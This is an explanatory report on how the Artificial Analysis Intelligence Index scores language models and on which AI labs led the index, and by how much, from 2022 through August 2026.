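# Which AI lab leads, and for how long, according to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

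## How the Intelligence Index is calculated and the charts are drawn

Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models and publishes the results. Its main measure is the Intelligence Index, a single score for each language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini). The score is a weighted average of the model's results on several tests, which the company calls evaluations. Models from every developer, or lab, take the same evaluations, so their scores can be used to rank the labs and measure the gap between first and second place. The company lists the Financial Times, The Economist and the US Federal Reserve among the institutions that have publicly cited its work.

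### The company and its customers

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, now chief executive and chief product officer respectively, started Artificial Analysis as a side project in 2023. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with the two founders, Hill-Smith recalls that he was building a legal research assistant and wanted the cheapest model that could handle each step. Almost nobody was comparing models independently. The website opened in January 2024, and two years later the company had just over 20 staff. Its backers include Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Shawn Wang, who conducts the interview under the name swyx.

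Artificial Analysis publishes its constantly updated charts on a free website. It also writes a quarterly State of AI report, with a free "Highlights" edition and a longer one for subscribers. In the Highlights edition for the end of 2025, the company advertised subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter and invited readers to join "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises". On the same page, it offered "AI Launch Support", a package of performance figures, brand assets and "independent validation" for companies releasing something new. Labs sometimes give Artificial Analysis private access to a model so it can run the tests before release.

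Artificial Analysis therefore sells services to the labs it ranks. The founders respond that customers pay for private benchmarking and advice, and that "no one pays to be on the website". They also describe a "mystery shopper" policy. A lab could give the company private access to a stronger model than the one it later sells, so the company opens accounts under other names and repeats the tests on the public version. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that no lab has objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors cannot cheat.

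The policy works well against that one trick. It doesn't cover judgment calls, such as which evaluations to include or when to replace them, and the only evidence for all these safeguards is the company's own word. However, Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and grading rules in unusual detail. It also runs the tests itself, which removes a known source of distortion. Hill-Smith says that when labs report their own results, each words its instructions to the model differently, which matters when they are competing over a few points.

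### The score in version 5.0.1

The company revises the index often and numbers each edition. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has nine evaluations in four categories, and each category makes up 25% of the score. Artificial Analysis gives these weights in its methodology:

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce reports, spreadsheets and slides for long business projects | 15% |
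| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainer to accept | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands into a computer | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Complete scientific research tasks in the same way | 15% |
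| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts (10%) and avoid making them up (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions from a revised Humanity's Last Exam | 10% |

The index is the sum of each result (on a scale of 0 to 100) multiplied by its weight. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model designs, provides an example that can be used to check this. Under version 5.0, which has the same weights, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. The plain average of the four is 26.05, and the official score was 26.0.

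An evaluation's weight also determines how much a difference in its scores affects the index. A model that beats another by 10 points on an evaluation with a 10% weight gains 1 point on the index. The hard subset of CritPt has 40 physics problems, so solving only four more of them on every attempt adds 1 point to the index. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a point corresponds to six or seven of the 66 tasks.

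AA-Briefcase needs an extra step, because its result is an Elo rating, a figure computed from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. AI judges look at two models' documents for the same task and pick the one with the better analysis, or the better presentation. The company turns the results of a pass/fail checklist into head-to-head matches too, and combines everything into one rating. It then converts the rating to a fraction:

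(Elo − 500) / 2000

An Elo of 1500 converts to a score of 0.5, which adds 7.5 points to the index at a weight of 15%. Each additional 100 Elo adds 0.75 points. Ratings below 500 add nothing, and ratings above 2500 add the full 15 points. Elo ratings drift as new models enter the comparisons, so the company freezes the rating it uses when it adds a model to the index. As Raschka points out, the Elo on a model's page can later differ from the one used in its score.

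An index score depends heavily on how strictly the tests are marked, so a score of 50 does not mean that a model can do half of what an expert can. In GDP.pdf, an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion, and in AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks a single business rule gets no credit for the task. AA-Omniscience can be lenient. Its smaller component depends on how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so a model that declined every question would still earn 5 index points.

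AI models also do much of the marking. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to judge the head-to-head comparisons in AA-Briefcase and reduce bias towards any one model family. Four other evaluations, which together carry 45% of the total weight, use a single OpenAI model as judge. Bias is probably a small concern in HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, because the judge only compares an answer with a known solution. There is more room for it in FrontierCode, where the judge grades code quality against a rubric, although automatic tests decide part of the result.

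### Reading a frontier chart

A frontier chart plots index scores over time, with one line for each lab. The line shows the highest score the lab has reached by each date. It rises when the lab releases a model that beats its previous best and otherwise stays flat. Meta, for example, released no new model between April 2025 and the end of that year, so its line stayed flat for eight months while other labs' lines rose above it.

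The 2025 editions of State of AI contain charts of this kind. Artificial Analysis now uses a different scale for the charts over time on its website, the Progress Index, which it designed to compare models released years apart. It still uses the Intelligence Index for the website's bar chart of each lab's current best model.

There are three ways to measure a lead on a frontier chart. The first is the gap, which is the vertical distance, in index points, between the top model and the best model from any other lab. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 68 and xAI's Grok 4 at 65, a gap of 3.

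The horizontal distance is the number of months a rival needs to match a score. The same report used this measure loosely when it described more than a dozen labs as "mere months behind". Converting points into months requires knowing how fast the rival is improving. A lab that gains 2 points a month closes a 4-point gap in two months, while a lab that gains half a point a month takes eight. The true figure is known only once the rival has caught up. For a current leader, the time that has already passed is only a minimum.

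Time in the lead is how long a model, or a lab through successive models, has the highest score. The research group Epoch AI applied this measure to its own index and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A lab can lead for much longer than any of its models if it keeps releasing models that score higher than its previous best. Time in the lead ignores the size of the lead, so three months ahead by half a point counts the same as three months ahead by ten points.

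These measures can diverge. When several labs release strong models within weeks of each other, the time in the lead becomes very short, but a lab further down may still need half a year to reach the leaders' current score.

### How precise the scores are

Artificial Analysis usually publishes scores as whole numbers, and rounding alone can change the gap between two models by up to a point. If the published scores are 57 and 55, the real gap can be anything from 1 to 3 points. Models with the same published score can also differ by almost a point. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking from June with one decimal place, lists three models that round to 57: Claude Opus 4.7 at 57.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 57.2 and GPT-5.4 at 56.8.

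Chance also affects the scores. A model can give different answers to the same question on different days, so the company repeats many of its tests. Hill-Smith said in the Latent Space interview that the index is accurate to within 1 point either way, or better, at 95% confidence. If two scores each have an independent error of 1 point, the error on the gap between them is about 1.4 points either way (the square root of 1² + 1²), so a 1-point lead could easily be due to chance.

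Hill-Smith was talking about version 3, and there is no good reason to apply his figure to version 5.0.1, which depends more on long, multi-step tasks. The company runs AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks and 15% of the weight, only once per model. Even repeated runs would measure only how much a model's own results vary, not the effect of the choice of evaluations and weights. A different but equally sensible choice could put another lab first.

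Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they compute before answering. The charts show each model at its best-scoring setting, whatever the cost. This is reasonable for comparing the highest scores labs can reach, but less useful to a buyer who would never pay for the maximum setting. It also means a lab can move up by offering a more expensive setting.

The evaluations are mainly English text. Some tests, including HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, provide images to models that accept them, but Artificial Analysis measures speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately. Strength in Chinese or audio therefore adds little to a lab's score on the index.

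Finally, the charts cover only models that the company can test. These may include restricted models, since the company marks some as having no publicly available API, meaning that outside developers cannot connect to them. The charts leave out any model that a lab keeps entirely to itself, so if a lab finishes a strong model and holds it back for six months, the lab's line rises six months late.

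### Why the index changes

Artificial Analysis has used nine numbered versions of the index in 2026 alone. One reason is that evaluations become saturated, meaning that the best models all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. For this reason, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with version 4.2 in September. Hill-Smith has said that even fairly small models would now solve nearly everything in version 1.

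Another reason is gaming. A lab that has the questions and answers can train on them, so the company has moved weight to held-out test sets, whose questions or answers stay private. Their share doubled to 40% in version 4.2 and rose to 45% in version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis. Counted in the same way, it is 60% in version 5.0.1. However, outsiders cannot rerun the held-out tests to check the scores. Keeping tests private also doesn't stop labs from working hardest on whatever people measure, a milder problem that Hill-Smith describes. He says models have become exceptionally good at competition mathematics without a matching gain in everyday usefulness.

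Some revisions correct grading mistakes. Until version 4.2, a coding evaluation called SciCode stopped programs after 60 seconds and so failed some that were slow but correct. The company raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results. It also says it held back updates in 2026 to keep the index stable while labs were launching major models.

After a revision, the company scores models again on the new evaluations, and scores can change a lot even though the models have not. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1, and 51 in September under version 4.3. The 12-point drop comes from the change of version, so a frontier chart has to use a single version throughout. For its 2025 year-end report, the company redrew the whole chart using version 4.0. Older models may drop off a redrawn chart because rescoring takes time and money. In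 early November 2026, shortly after version 5.0 appeared, Raschka found new scores for only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that had a page on the company's site.

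## 2022 to 2025: OpenAI's lead, its interruptions and its narrowing

OpenAI had the top model on the Intelligence Index for most of the period between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2025. Rivals overtook it at least twice in 2025. By the end of December, it led by a point or two or had no lead, depending on the index version.

Artificial Analysis covered the competition between AI labs in a review of 2024, three quarterly editions of State of AI and a year-end edition for 2025. It seems not to have published a separate fourth-quarter edition. In January 2026, the company's *Insights* page, which lists its free reports, went no further than Q3, and the year-end edition covers the remaining months.

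| Edition | Index version | Leader | Best models from other labs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 review | 1 | o1 (OpenAI) 90 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) 82, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) 80 | 8 |
| Q1 2025 | 2.0 | o4-mini (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), Grok 3 (xAI) | – |
| Q2 2025 | 2.0 | Grok 4 (xAI) 73 | o3-pro (OpenAI) 71, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) 70, DeepSeek R1 68 | 2 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.0 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) 68 | Grok 4 (xAI) 65, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) 63, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) 60 | 3 |
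| Year-end 2025 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) 50 or 51 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) 49, Gemini 3 Pro (Google) 48 | 1 or 2 |

The Q1 edition's commentary ranks the models without giving scores, and the year-end scores come from press reports. Only the Q1 and Q2 editions use the same version of the index.

### The lead before 2025

Artificial Analysis did not exist when ChatGPT came out, so it reconstructed the early race in its *AI Review 2024 Highlights* (2024). The review used version 1 of the index, then called the Quality Index, which averaged four tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (science), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). For some older models, the company estimated scores from the labs' own claims.

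In this account, OpenAI started the race with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and other labs spent the next 18 months catching up. OpenAI's own scores rose only slightly, from 74 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 78 for GPT-4o in May 2024. That slow pace fits Epoch AI's finding that GPT-4 led for about a year.

By October 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed GPT-4o with a score of 80. OpenAI still led because it had released o1-preview, which scored 86, a month earlier. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. The full o1 followed in December with a score of 90, 8 points above Google's best model. Artificial Analysis estimated that score from OpenAI's claims, so o1-preview's 4-point lead over the same Google model is the safer figure.

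OpenAI may have lost the lead for a while in 2024. One chart in the review includes only models that raised the top score for their type, either proprietary or open-weight (free for anyone to download). Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the proprietary line, between GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview. But elsewhere in the review, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 76, lower than that of GPT-4o, which was already out.

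### Reasoning models spread and Grok 4 takes the lead

Version 2.0 replaced version 1 on February 11, 2025. It had seven evaluations, including MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam, two coding tests and problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition.

OpenAI's advantage at the start of 2025 came from its reasoning models, but other labs soon released their own. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January. Google, Anthropic and xAI had reasoning models by the time of the *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025), which includes models released as late as April. In that report, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's o4-mini first, closely followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Its May report, *State of AI: China* (2025), put another OpenAI model, o3, first.

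The Q1 edition also contains mixed evidence on whether Google led for a few weeks. Artificial Analysis wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had both widened the gap between proprietary and open-weight models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on March 25, three weeks before o4-mini, and could have widened the gap only by setting a new top score. But in the same edition, Artificial Analysis wrote that Google was "closer than ever" to having the top model, which implies that Google had never had it.

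In the *State of AI Q2 2025 Highlights Report* (2025), Artificial Analysis announced that OpenAI had lost the lead "for the first time". The new leader was Grok 4 from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which had launched its first model less than 500 days earlier. Grok 4 scored 73, two points more than OpenAI's o3-pro. It came out on July 9, after the second quarter ended but in time for the report.

Artificial Analysis was referring to this loss in its Q3 edition when it described OpenAI as regaining a lead it had "briefly lost last quarter". Grok 4 had led for 29 days when OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7.

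### Three revisions in a month

Artificial Analysis changed the index three times around the release of GPT-5, according to the version history in its methodology:

- Version 2.1 (August 5) added IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. It also replaced MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME problems with the 2025 AIME problems.
- Version 2.2 (August 6) added AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents.
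- Version 3.0 (September 2) added two tests of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. These were Terminal-Bench Hard, a forerunner of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and τ²-Bench Telecom, in which the model helps a simulated customer fix a phone problem.

GPT-5 therefore arrived one day after the second of these revisions, and it took first place on different tests from those Grok 4 had led. The State of AI reports include no version 2.0 score for GPT-5, so it is unclear whether it would also have won on the old tests. It did outscore Grok 4 on the version 3.0 tests.

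The Q3 2025 edition used version 3.0. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, scored 68, followed by Grok 4 at 65, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 63 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60. The four labs behind these models held the top seven places. DeepSeek, fourth in the previous edition, was no longer among them.

Some of the changes since the Q2 edition came from the new tests. Grok 4 fell from 73 to 65 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 70 to 60, so the gap between them grew from 3 points to 5 without a new model from either lab. Anthropic's rise to third place coincided with a new model and the new agent tests, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

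In this edition, the gap between first and second place was 3 points, compared with 2 in the Q2 edition, and the gap between first and fourth was 8, compared with 5. These figures give little support for Artificial Analysis's description of the race as "closer than ever", although the change of version makes the comparisons unreliable.

### A tie in December 2025

Google took the lead when it released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* (2025), published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 on version 3.0 of the index, three points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" on December 1 and told staff to concentrate on improving the models.

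GPT-5.2 followed on December 11 and also scored 73, which tied OpenAI with Google for first place after Google had led alone for 23 days. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also reported the tie in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* (2025). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November, had 70.

OpenAI drew level when GPT-5.2 scored 73, three points more than GPT-5.1. The gain reflects both a better model and more computation per answer, because GPT-5.2 was run at a new setting, xhigh, and GPT-5.1 at high.

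### How version 4.0 changed the order

In January 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0. It removed three saturated evaluations:

- MMLU-Pro (general knowledge)
- AIME 2025 (competition mathematics)
- LiveCodeBench (competition programming)

It added three others:

- GDPval-AA (producing documents, spreadsheets and slides like those people make at work)
- AA-Omniscience (factual recall)
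- CritPt (research-level physics)

The company kept seven evaluations and began weighting four categories equally: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general. The top score dropped from 73 to about 50, and the tie disappeared. The table combines figures from VentureBeat and from DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* (2026). DeepLearning.AI discloses that its founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis.

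| | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, version 3.0 | 73 | 70 | 73 |
| Index, version 4.0 | 50 or 51 | 49 | 48 |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 1428 or 1442 | 1399 or 1403 | – |
| AA-Omniscience: correct answers | – | 43% | 54% |
| AA-Omniscience: hallucination rate | – | 58% | 88% |
| CritPt | 11.6% | 4.6% | 9.1% |

The removed tests did little to separate the two leaders. On AIME 2025, for example, both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 96%. The new tests separated them more, and GDPval-AA probably hurt Google the most. DeepLearning.AI listed GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, in third place with an Elo of 1185. If that list is complete apart from second models by the same lab, Gemini 3 Pro was more than 200 points behind Opus 4.5. Under the standard Elo formula, Opus would win about three out of four comparisons with a lead of that size.

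AA-Omniscience also helped Anthropic overtake Google. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.5, but it had a much higher hallucination rate. When it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. Correct answers and the avoidance of hallucinations each made up 6.25% of the index, so Gemini 3 Pro earned about 4.1 index points (6.25% of 54, plus 6.25% of 12) and Opus 4.5 earned about 5.3 (6.25% of 43, plus 6.25% of 42). The 1.2-point difference is larger than Anthropic's whole lead over Google on the index.

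CritPt helped Google against Anthropic, but only slightly. Gemini's advantage of 4.5 percentage points on CritPt would add less than half a point to the index, even at the 10% weight the evaluation had in later versions. These calculations don't explain the whole change, because Artificial Analysis also reweighted the seven evaluations it kept.

GDPval-AA may not be a reliable tiebreaker. Its tasks come from GDPval, a dataset made by OpenAI, whose model came first. The judge was a Google model, though, so bias in the judging is unlikely to explain Google's poor result. Mowshowitz also quotes Adam Karvonen, who knew only one of the fields GDPval covers, manufacturing. The benchmark rated a Claude Opus model close to human experts in that field, but Karvonen thought the model was "completely awful" at the tasks he gave it.

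The new order is also within, or close to, the margin of error, which Artificial Analysis put at less than 1 point either way for each score, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reported a score of 50 for GPT-5.2, one point ahead of Opus 4.5, while DeepLearning.AI reported 51. The difference may be due to Artificial Analysis revising its GDPval-AA ratings while version 4.0 was in use.

The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2, which ranked first, cost $2,322 to run through the version 4.0 tests, compared with $1,510 for Opus 4.5 and $988 for Gemini 3 Pro.

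### Did OpenAI begin and end 2025 in the lead?

Artificial Analysis used version 4.0 of the index for its year-end edition. It wrote that OpenAI "began and ended 2025 with the most capable language model" and that its lead was "narrower than ever".

OpenAI began 2025 ahead under every version of the index. Its o1 model led by 8 points on version 1 in December 2024, and Artificial Analysis still described OpenAI's early lead as decisive after redrawing the chart with version 4.0.

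OpenAI ended the year ahead only under version 4.0. Under version 3.0, which was in use in December, OpenAI and Google were tied. Who led in the weeks before GPT-5.2 also depends on the version. Under version 3.0, Google led with Gemini 3 Pro. Under version 4.0, Opus 4.5 scores one point more than Gemini 3 Pro and ranks directly behind GPT-5.2, so Anthropic would have led from the release of Opus 4.5 on November 24 until GPT-5.2 came out on December 11.

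The claim about the narrowest lead is the weakest. Under version 3.0, OpenAI no longer had a lead. Under version 4.0 it led by a point or two, but its lead had probably been just as small earlier in the year. In the version 2.0 scores from the Q2 edition, o3-pro was one point ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these were the best two models available in the weeks before Grok 4. Confirming the claim would require version 4.0 scores for both models.

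The year-end edition is also inconsistent about which labs were behind OpenAI. On pages 11 and 14, Artificial Analysis names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the leaders. The heading on page 15 names OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, "with a significant gap" to the rest. The version 4.0 scores support the first list, since Gemini 3 Pro was in third place, one point behind Opus 4.5. The page 15 heading is probably left over from the Q3 edition, which has a nearly identical heading and dates from when Grok 4 was in second place.

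## January to August 2026: frequent changes of leader and six labs near the top

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic traded or shared first place on the Intelligence Index until late May 2026. Anthropic then took the lead with Claude Opus 4.8 and still had it at the end of August, after twice replacing its top model.

Artificial Analysis doesn't seem to have published a free State of AI report on any of the first three quarters of 2026. The newest public edition covers models released up to the end of 2025, so the sequence of leaders in 2026 has to come from the posts the company writes when it tests a major new model.

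The closest thing to a report is a talk that co-founder George Cameron gave in early June, available as Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. His chart of the leading labs' releases showed more in the previous three months than ever before, which he took as evidence that progress had not slowed. The frequent releases also help explain why the top model changed so often.

### Ten models in first place

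Ten models led the index or tied for first place between January and August. In this table, a model's time in the lead runs from its release until the release of a higher-scoring model. Gaps of less than 1 point count as ties.

| Model | Lab | Released | Index version | Score | Gap to best rival lab | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Dec 11, 2025 | 4.0 | 50 or 51 | 1 or 2 | 56 (35 in 2026) |
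| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Feb 5 | 4.0 | 53 | 2 or 3 at first | Up to 14 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | Feb 5 | 4.0 | 54 | 1 | Up to 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | Feb 19 | 4.0 | 57.2 | 3, then tied | 14 alone, 49 tied |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Mar 5 | 4.0 | 56.8 | Tied | 49 tied |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Apr 16 | 4.0 | 57.3 | Tied (0.1 ahead) | 7 tied |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Apr 23 | 4.0 | 60.2 | 3 | 35 |
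| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | May 28 | 4.0 | 61.4 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Jun 9 | 4.0, then 4.1 | 64.9, then 60 | 5, then 1 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Jul 24 | 4.1, then 4.1.1 | 61, then 63 | 2 | 39 |

Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) gives the release dates of the Claude Opus models up to 4.8, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.4* gives the release date of GPT-5.4.

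Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were both released on February 5. Artificial Analysis tested Opus 4.6 first, so Opus 4.6 took first place. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported at the time that GPT-5.3 Codex was still untested and would probably pull ahead in coding. GPT-5.3 Codex later scored 54, one point more than Opus 4.6. A frontier chart drawn by release date would therefore never show Opus 4.6 in the lead, although a one-point difference is within the margin of error.

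Google led alone for two weeks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, until OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tied with it. When Anthropic's Opus 4.7 joined the tie in April, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) called it "the greatest tie in Artificial Analysis history" and advised readers to ignore the decimals.

The three tied models led on different tests. Anthropic's led on GDPval-AA, which tests office work. OpenAI's led on Terminal-Bench Hard, CritPt and the long-document test AA-LCR. Google's led on the other evaluations Artificial Analysis listed, which mostly tested knowledge and science. The tie therefore depended on the weight given to each kind of test, and those weights changed two months later.

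GPT-5.5 ended the tie after a week. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5's largest gains over GPT-5.4 were on AA-Omniscience and the customer-service test τ²-Bench Telecom. At its medium setting, GPT-5.5 matched Opus 4.7's best score for about a quarter of the cost.

In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced Opus 4.8 as the new leader, 1.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5. That lead is smaller than the error on a gap between two scores, which is about 1.4 points, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic overtook OpenAI on May 28. Anthropic's lead became clear 12 days later, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9, nearly 5 points more than any other lab's best model.

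### How long Anthropic led

Anthropic held first place for 96 days, from May 28 until September 1, with Opus 4.8 (12 days), Fable 5 (45 days) and Opus 5 (39 days).

Counted by lab, the 243 days from January to August divide as follows:

- Anthropic led for 96 days, all of them after May 28.
- OpenAI led for 70 days, half with GPT-5.2 and half with GPT-5.5.
- Google led for 14 days.
- Two or three labs were tied for 49 days.
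- The remaining 14 days, in February, go to either Anthropic or OpenAI.

Replacing a top model can also protect a lab's lead. By July 10, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had come within a point of Fable 5. Two weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 5, which Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) described as "effectively tied" with Fable 5, at 61 to 60. Opus 5's main advantage was that it cost 26% less per task, but it also widened Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from 1 point to 2.

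The next leader was another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, which came out one day too late to be included in the table. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 66, five points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, the highest-scoring models from other labs.

### Version 4.1 gives half the weight to agents

On June 16, a week after the launch of Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index. Three agent tests now made up half of the score:

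- **GDPval-AA v2 (20%)** lets models take up to 250 steps on a task, up from 100. A rotating panel of leading models judges the results, and an Elo of 1000 represents human performance.
- **Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%)** replaced Terminal-Bench Hard.
- **τ³-Bench Banking (14%)** replaced τ²-Bench Telecom, so the simulated customer now needs help from a bank instead of a phone company.

Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience had 12% each, SciCode had 8%, and GPQA Diamond, AA-LCR and CritPt had 6% each. The company removed IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions, because it was saturated.

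| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | −5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |

The revision barely changed how Anthropic and OpenAI compared, but it put Google much further behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 3 points behind GPT-5.5 to 9, though neither model had changed. In April, it had trailed GPT-5.5 by about 470 Elo points on the first version of GDPval-AA, and it had led on IFBench, which no longer counted toward the index. The published scores don't show how much of the wider gap came from the new weights and how much from the harder tests.

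The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI stayed stable in version 4.1 because changes to the index cancelled out. The weight of correct answers on AA-Omniscience rose from 6.25% to 8%, while the weight of avoiding hallucinations fell from 6.25% to 4%. This helped GPT-5.5, which answered 57% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 47% and 36% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's advantage over GPT-5.5 on this evaluation shrank from about 2.5 index points to 1.2. Since its overall lead stayed at about a point, the other changes must have helped Anthropic by a similar amount.

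### Version 4.1.1 changes the graders

Version 4.1.1, introduced on August 6, was a much smaller revision. It corrected grading errors in τ³-Bench Banking that had affected models that ran into a problem and then recovered. Artificial Analysis also replaced the three older models that graded Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience with one newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Artificial Analysis wrote that most models moved by less than a point. The top models each gained more than a point, even allowing for rounding. Opus 5 rose from 61 to 63, and by September 1 Fable 5 had gone from 60 to 62 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 59 to 61. The gaps between them stayed the same, so there is no sign that the OpenAI grader favored OpenAI's top model over Anthropic's.

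Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the largest increase, 2.7 points. Meta was too far behind for this to affect who led, but the increase was larger than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI at the time.

### The leader that nobody could use

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of its 45 days in first place. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government banned foreign nationals from using it, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

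According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

When version 4.1 appeared in mid-June, Artificial Analysis therefore reported two leaders. Fable 5 had the highest score, 60, but the best available model was Opus 4.8, at 56. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55, so Anthropic led by 5 points with Fable 5 included and by 1 point without it. The 5-point lead is the better measure of what the labs could build, but for someone choosing a model that week, Anthropic and OpenAI were practically tied.

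A frontier chart can't show this interruption, because a lab's line never falls, even when the lab withdraws its best model.

Government pressure may also have delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported on July 1 that OpenAI had been asked to limit the model to vetted partners. Artificial Analysis dates the model's launch to the following week. An earlier public release would have shortened the time Fable 5 was clearly ahead.

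Fable 5's score also includes some answers from Opus 4.8, which can respond instead when Fable 5's safeguards flag a request. This happened in about 8% of the index's tasks and probably had little effect on the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place, and it scores about 7 points lower than Fable 5 on that exam. If those questions were typical, the switch lowered Fable 5's exam score by roughly 0.6 points, which is less than 0.1 points on the index.

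### Six labs above 50

In mid-July, the number of labs with a model above 50 reached six, up from two in early June. Four of the six labs released new models within eight days, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), which lists these scores:

| Lab | Best model on July 17 | Score (version 4.1) | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | June 9 |
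| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | By July 10 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 57 | July 16 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok 4.5 | 54 | July 8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 51 | Mid-June |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | By July 10 |

Artificial Analysis wrote that Fable 5's lead had narrowed from four points to one. The four-point lead was over Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Fable 5's lead over the best model from another lab narrowed from five points to one.

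The top three labs were within three points of each other, compared with about two points in January and half a point in April, though those earlier scores were on version 4.0 of the index. More labs than before were within ten points of the leader. The count of six depends on that cutoff, because two of the labs only just passed it, and a cutoff of 55 would have left three.

Google, which had shared first place until April 23, is missing from the list. The company's statement that only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached 51 before June is true only of the rescored results, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 on version 4.0.

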